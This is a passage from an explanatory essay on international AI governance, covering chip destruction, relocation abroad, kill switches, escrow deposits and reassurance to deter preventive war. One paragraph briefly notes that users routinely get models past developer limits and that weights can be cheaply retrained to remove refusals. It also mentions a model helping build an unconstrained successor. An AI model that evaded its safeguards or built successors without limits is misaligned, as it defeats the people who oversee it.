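At $500,000 for sixteen, H100s cost about $31,000 each, so buying and scrapping a stock equal to ten million of them would cost roughly $310 billion. Older chips would be worth less, but their owners would also lose the income from running models. In the United States, the Constitution would require the government to compensate owners whose chips it took. Scher and colleagues decided the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they think monitoring can work.

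Destroying only the chips would be expensive and might not delay AI development for long, because the factories would remain and a country that controlled one could be making AI chips again within months. Any hidden chips would also become more valuable. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips hardly matters when rivals have millions, but it could be decisive when they have none. Coe and Vaynman made the same point about a few hidden bombs in a world that had otherwise given up nuclear weapons.

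Moving chips abroad seems the most promising compromise. Owners could keep using them over the internet, as cloud customers do, while the host country could cut off their access. The host would need to be strong enough to resist pressure from the owner and neutral enough for the owner's rival to trust. Few countries are both, and any that agreed to host the chips would become a target in a crisis.

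Kill switches are cheaper, but if each government could instantly disable the other's AI systems, each might be tempted to do it first in a crisis. Licences that expired gradually would be safer, because governments would have some time to talk after a mistake.

### A promise not to use the advantage

All these proposals try to stop anyone from gaining an overwhelming lead. Patell and Guest ask what could reassure other states if the United States gained one anyway. They examine a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They want to avert a *preventive war*, in which a frightened rival attacks before the other side gains its advantage.

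The power shift and type shift problems both make this promise hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and even sincere leaders may change once they have that power.

Sunk costs fail completely in their model because, as in the missile example, a government that means to cheat gains more from being trusted than an honest one does. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by using its advantage against a rival. That government would accept a sunk cost of up to 60 to avoid the war and take the 50 later, while a restrained one would accept no more than 10.

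With a refundable deposit, even the aggressive government would hold back if it stood to lose 50 or more, because the attack would not be worth carrying out. Both kinds of government would make the deposit, so it would not reveal which kind the United States had.

Patell and Guest add a calculation for the type shift, in which a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival will not attack as long as the probability of this shift, p, is no more than c ÷ V, where c is what the rival would lose in a war and V is what it would lose if the United States used its advantage. If V is ten times c, the rival will tolerate a chance of at most 10 per cent. They present the shift as a threat to a solution in which the penalty already exceeds the aggressive government's gain. But a penalty of that size would also restrain a government that became aggressive later. The shift undermines the solution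 when the penalty is too small or the gain grows to exceed it.

### Deposits, locks and missing capabilities

Deposits of this kind, which Patell and Guest call *escrow*, raise three practical problems:

- If the money comes back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for it and attack the next day.
- An amount that would restrain a country with powerful AI may be far more than any Congress would hand over.
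- The United States could use its new strength to take the deposit back by force.

The best proposed answer to the first problem is for the owner to deposit something it can use without ever getting it back, such as AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. This may also help with the second problem, because if the advantage depends on running AI on a huge scale, losing those chips at the start of a conflict would hurt the United States far more than their price suggests. The loss would hurt much less if the United States kept enough chips at home. To guard against theft, the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

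Foreclosure guarantees would remove the option itself. Developers could leave dangerous abilities out of their models, or train the models to refuse any request to attack another country's independence. Neither method is reliable today. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. A model that only did ordinary science might still invent something its owner could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

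Patell and Guest also consider weapons with built-in limits, such as a missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. That limit is fairly simple to build, because the missile only has to track its own location. A weapon that fired only in response to an attack would have to detect whether one had happened, and both sides would want to know how to fool it. Either kind would reassure a rival only if it made up a large part of the American arsenal and the United States could prove that it was not building weapons without such limits.

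The steps available now are weaker. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and close the gaps that let presidents delay telling it about covert action. But Patell and Guest note that presidents ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress first, so a foreign government would reasonably wonder whether a new law would have stopped them. Such steps can also alarm the people they are meant to reassure, because new rules on secret AI weapons, for instance, might suggest that the United States was about to have such weapons.

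### How worried would a rival be?

Patell and Guest are more hopeful than these difficulties might suggest. They think a rival may not be sure that AI can give anyone an overwhelming advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Modest measures could then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

The argument is sound within its limits. Suppose the rival thinks losing its independence would be twenty times as bad as a preventive war, so it will attack if it puts the chance of that loss above 5 per cent. If it gives the argument's three steps probabilities of 50, 50 and 40 per cent, the overall chance is 10 per cent and it attacks. If reassurance cuts the last probability to 15 per cent, the overall chance falls below 4 per cent and it does not attack.

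But progress in AI would remove much of the uncertainty. If the first two figures rose to 90 per cent, the same reassurance would leave the rival facing a 12 per cent chance, and it would attack. Measures that were good enough early on would have to become stronger as the United States neared the advantage, and the stronger measures depend mostly on technology that does not yet exist.

Another of their reasons is that a rival may expect the advantage to be temporary, so the promise would have to last only until the rival caught up. This fits poorly with their definition of a decisive advantage as one that a state could sustain indefinitely. A rival that feared such an advantage would expect the United States to use it to prevent anyone from catching up. The reason is more persuasive for a large but limited lead, which may be the more likely outcome.

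The best reason for optimism may be how terrible a preventive war would be. The figure of twenty to one applies to a rival that thinks it could strike and survive. If the rival expected the United States to answer with nuclear weapons, war might be half as bad as losing its independence, and it would attack only if it put the chance of that loss above 50 per cent. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. A rival that would never start a war may still respond to its fear in other ways, such as rushing its own AI development and taking less care over safety.
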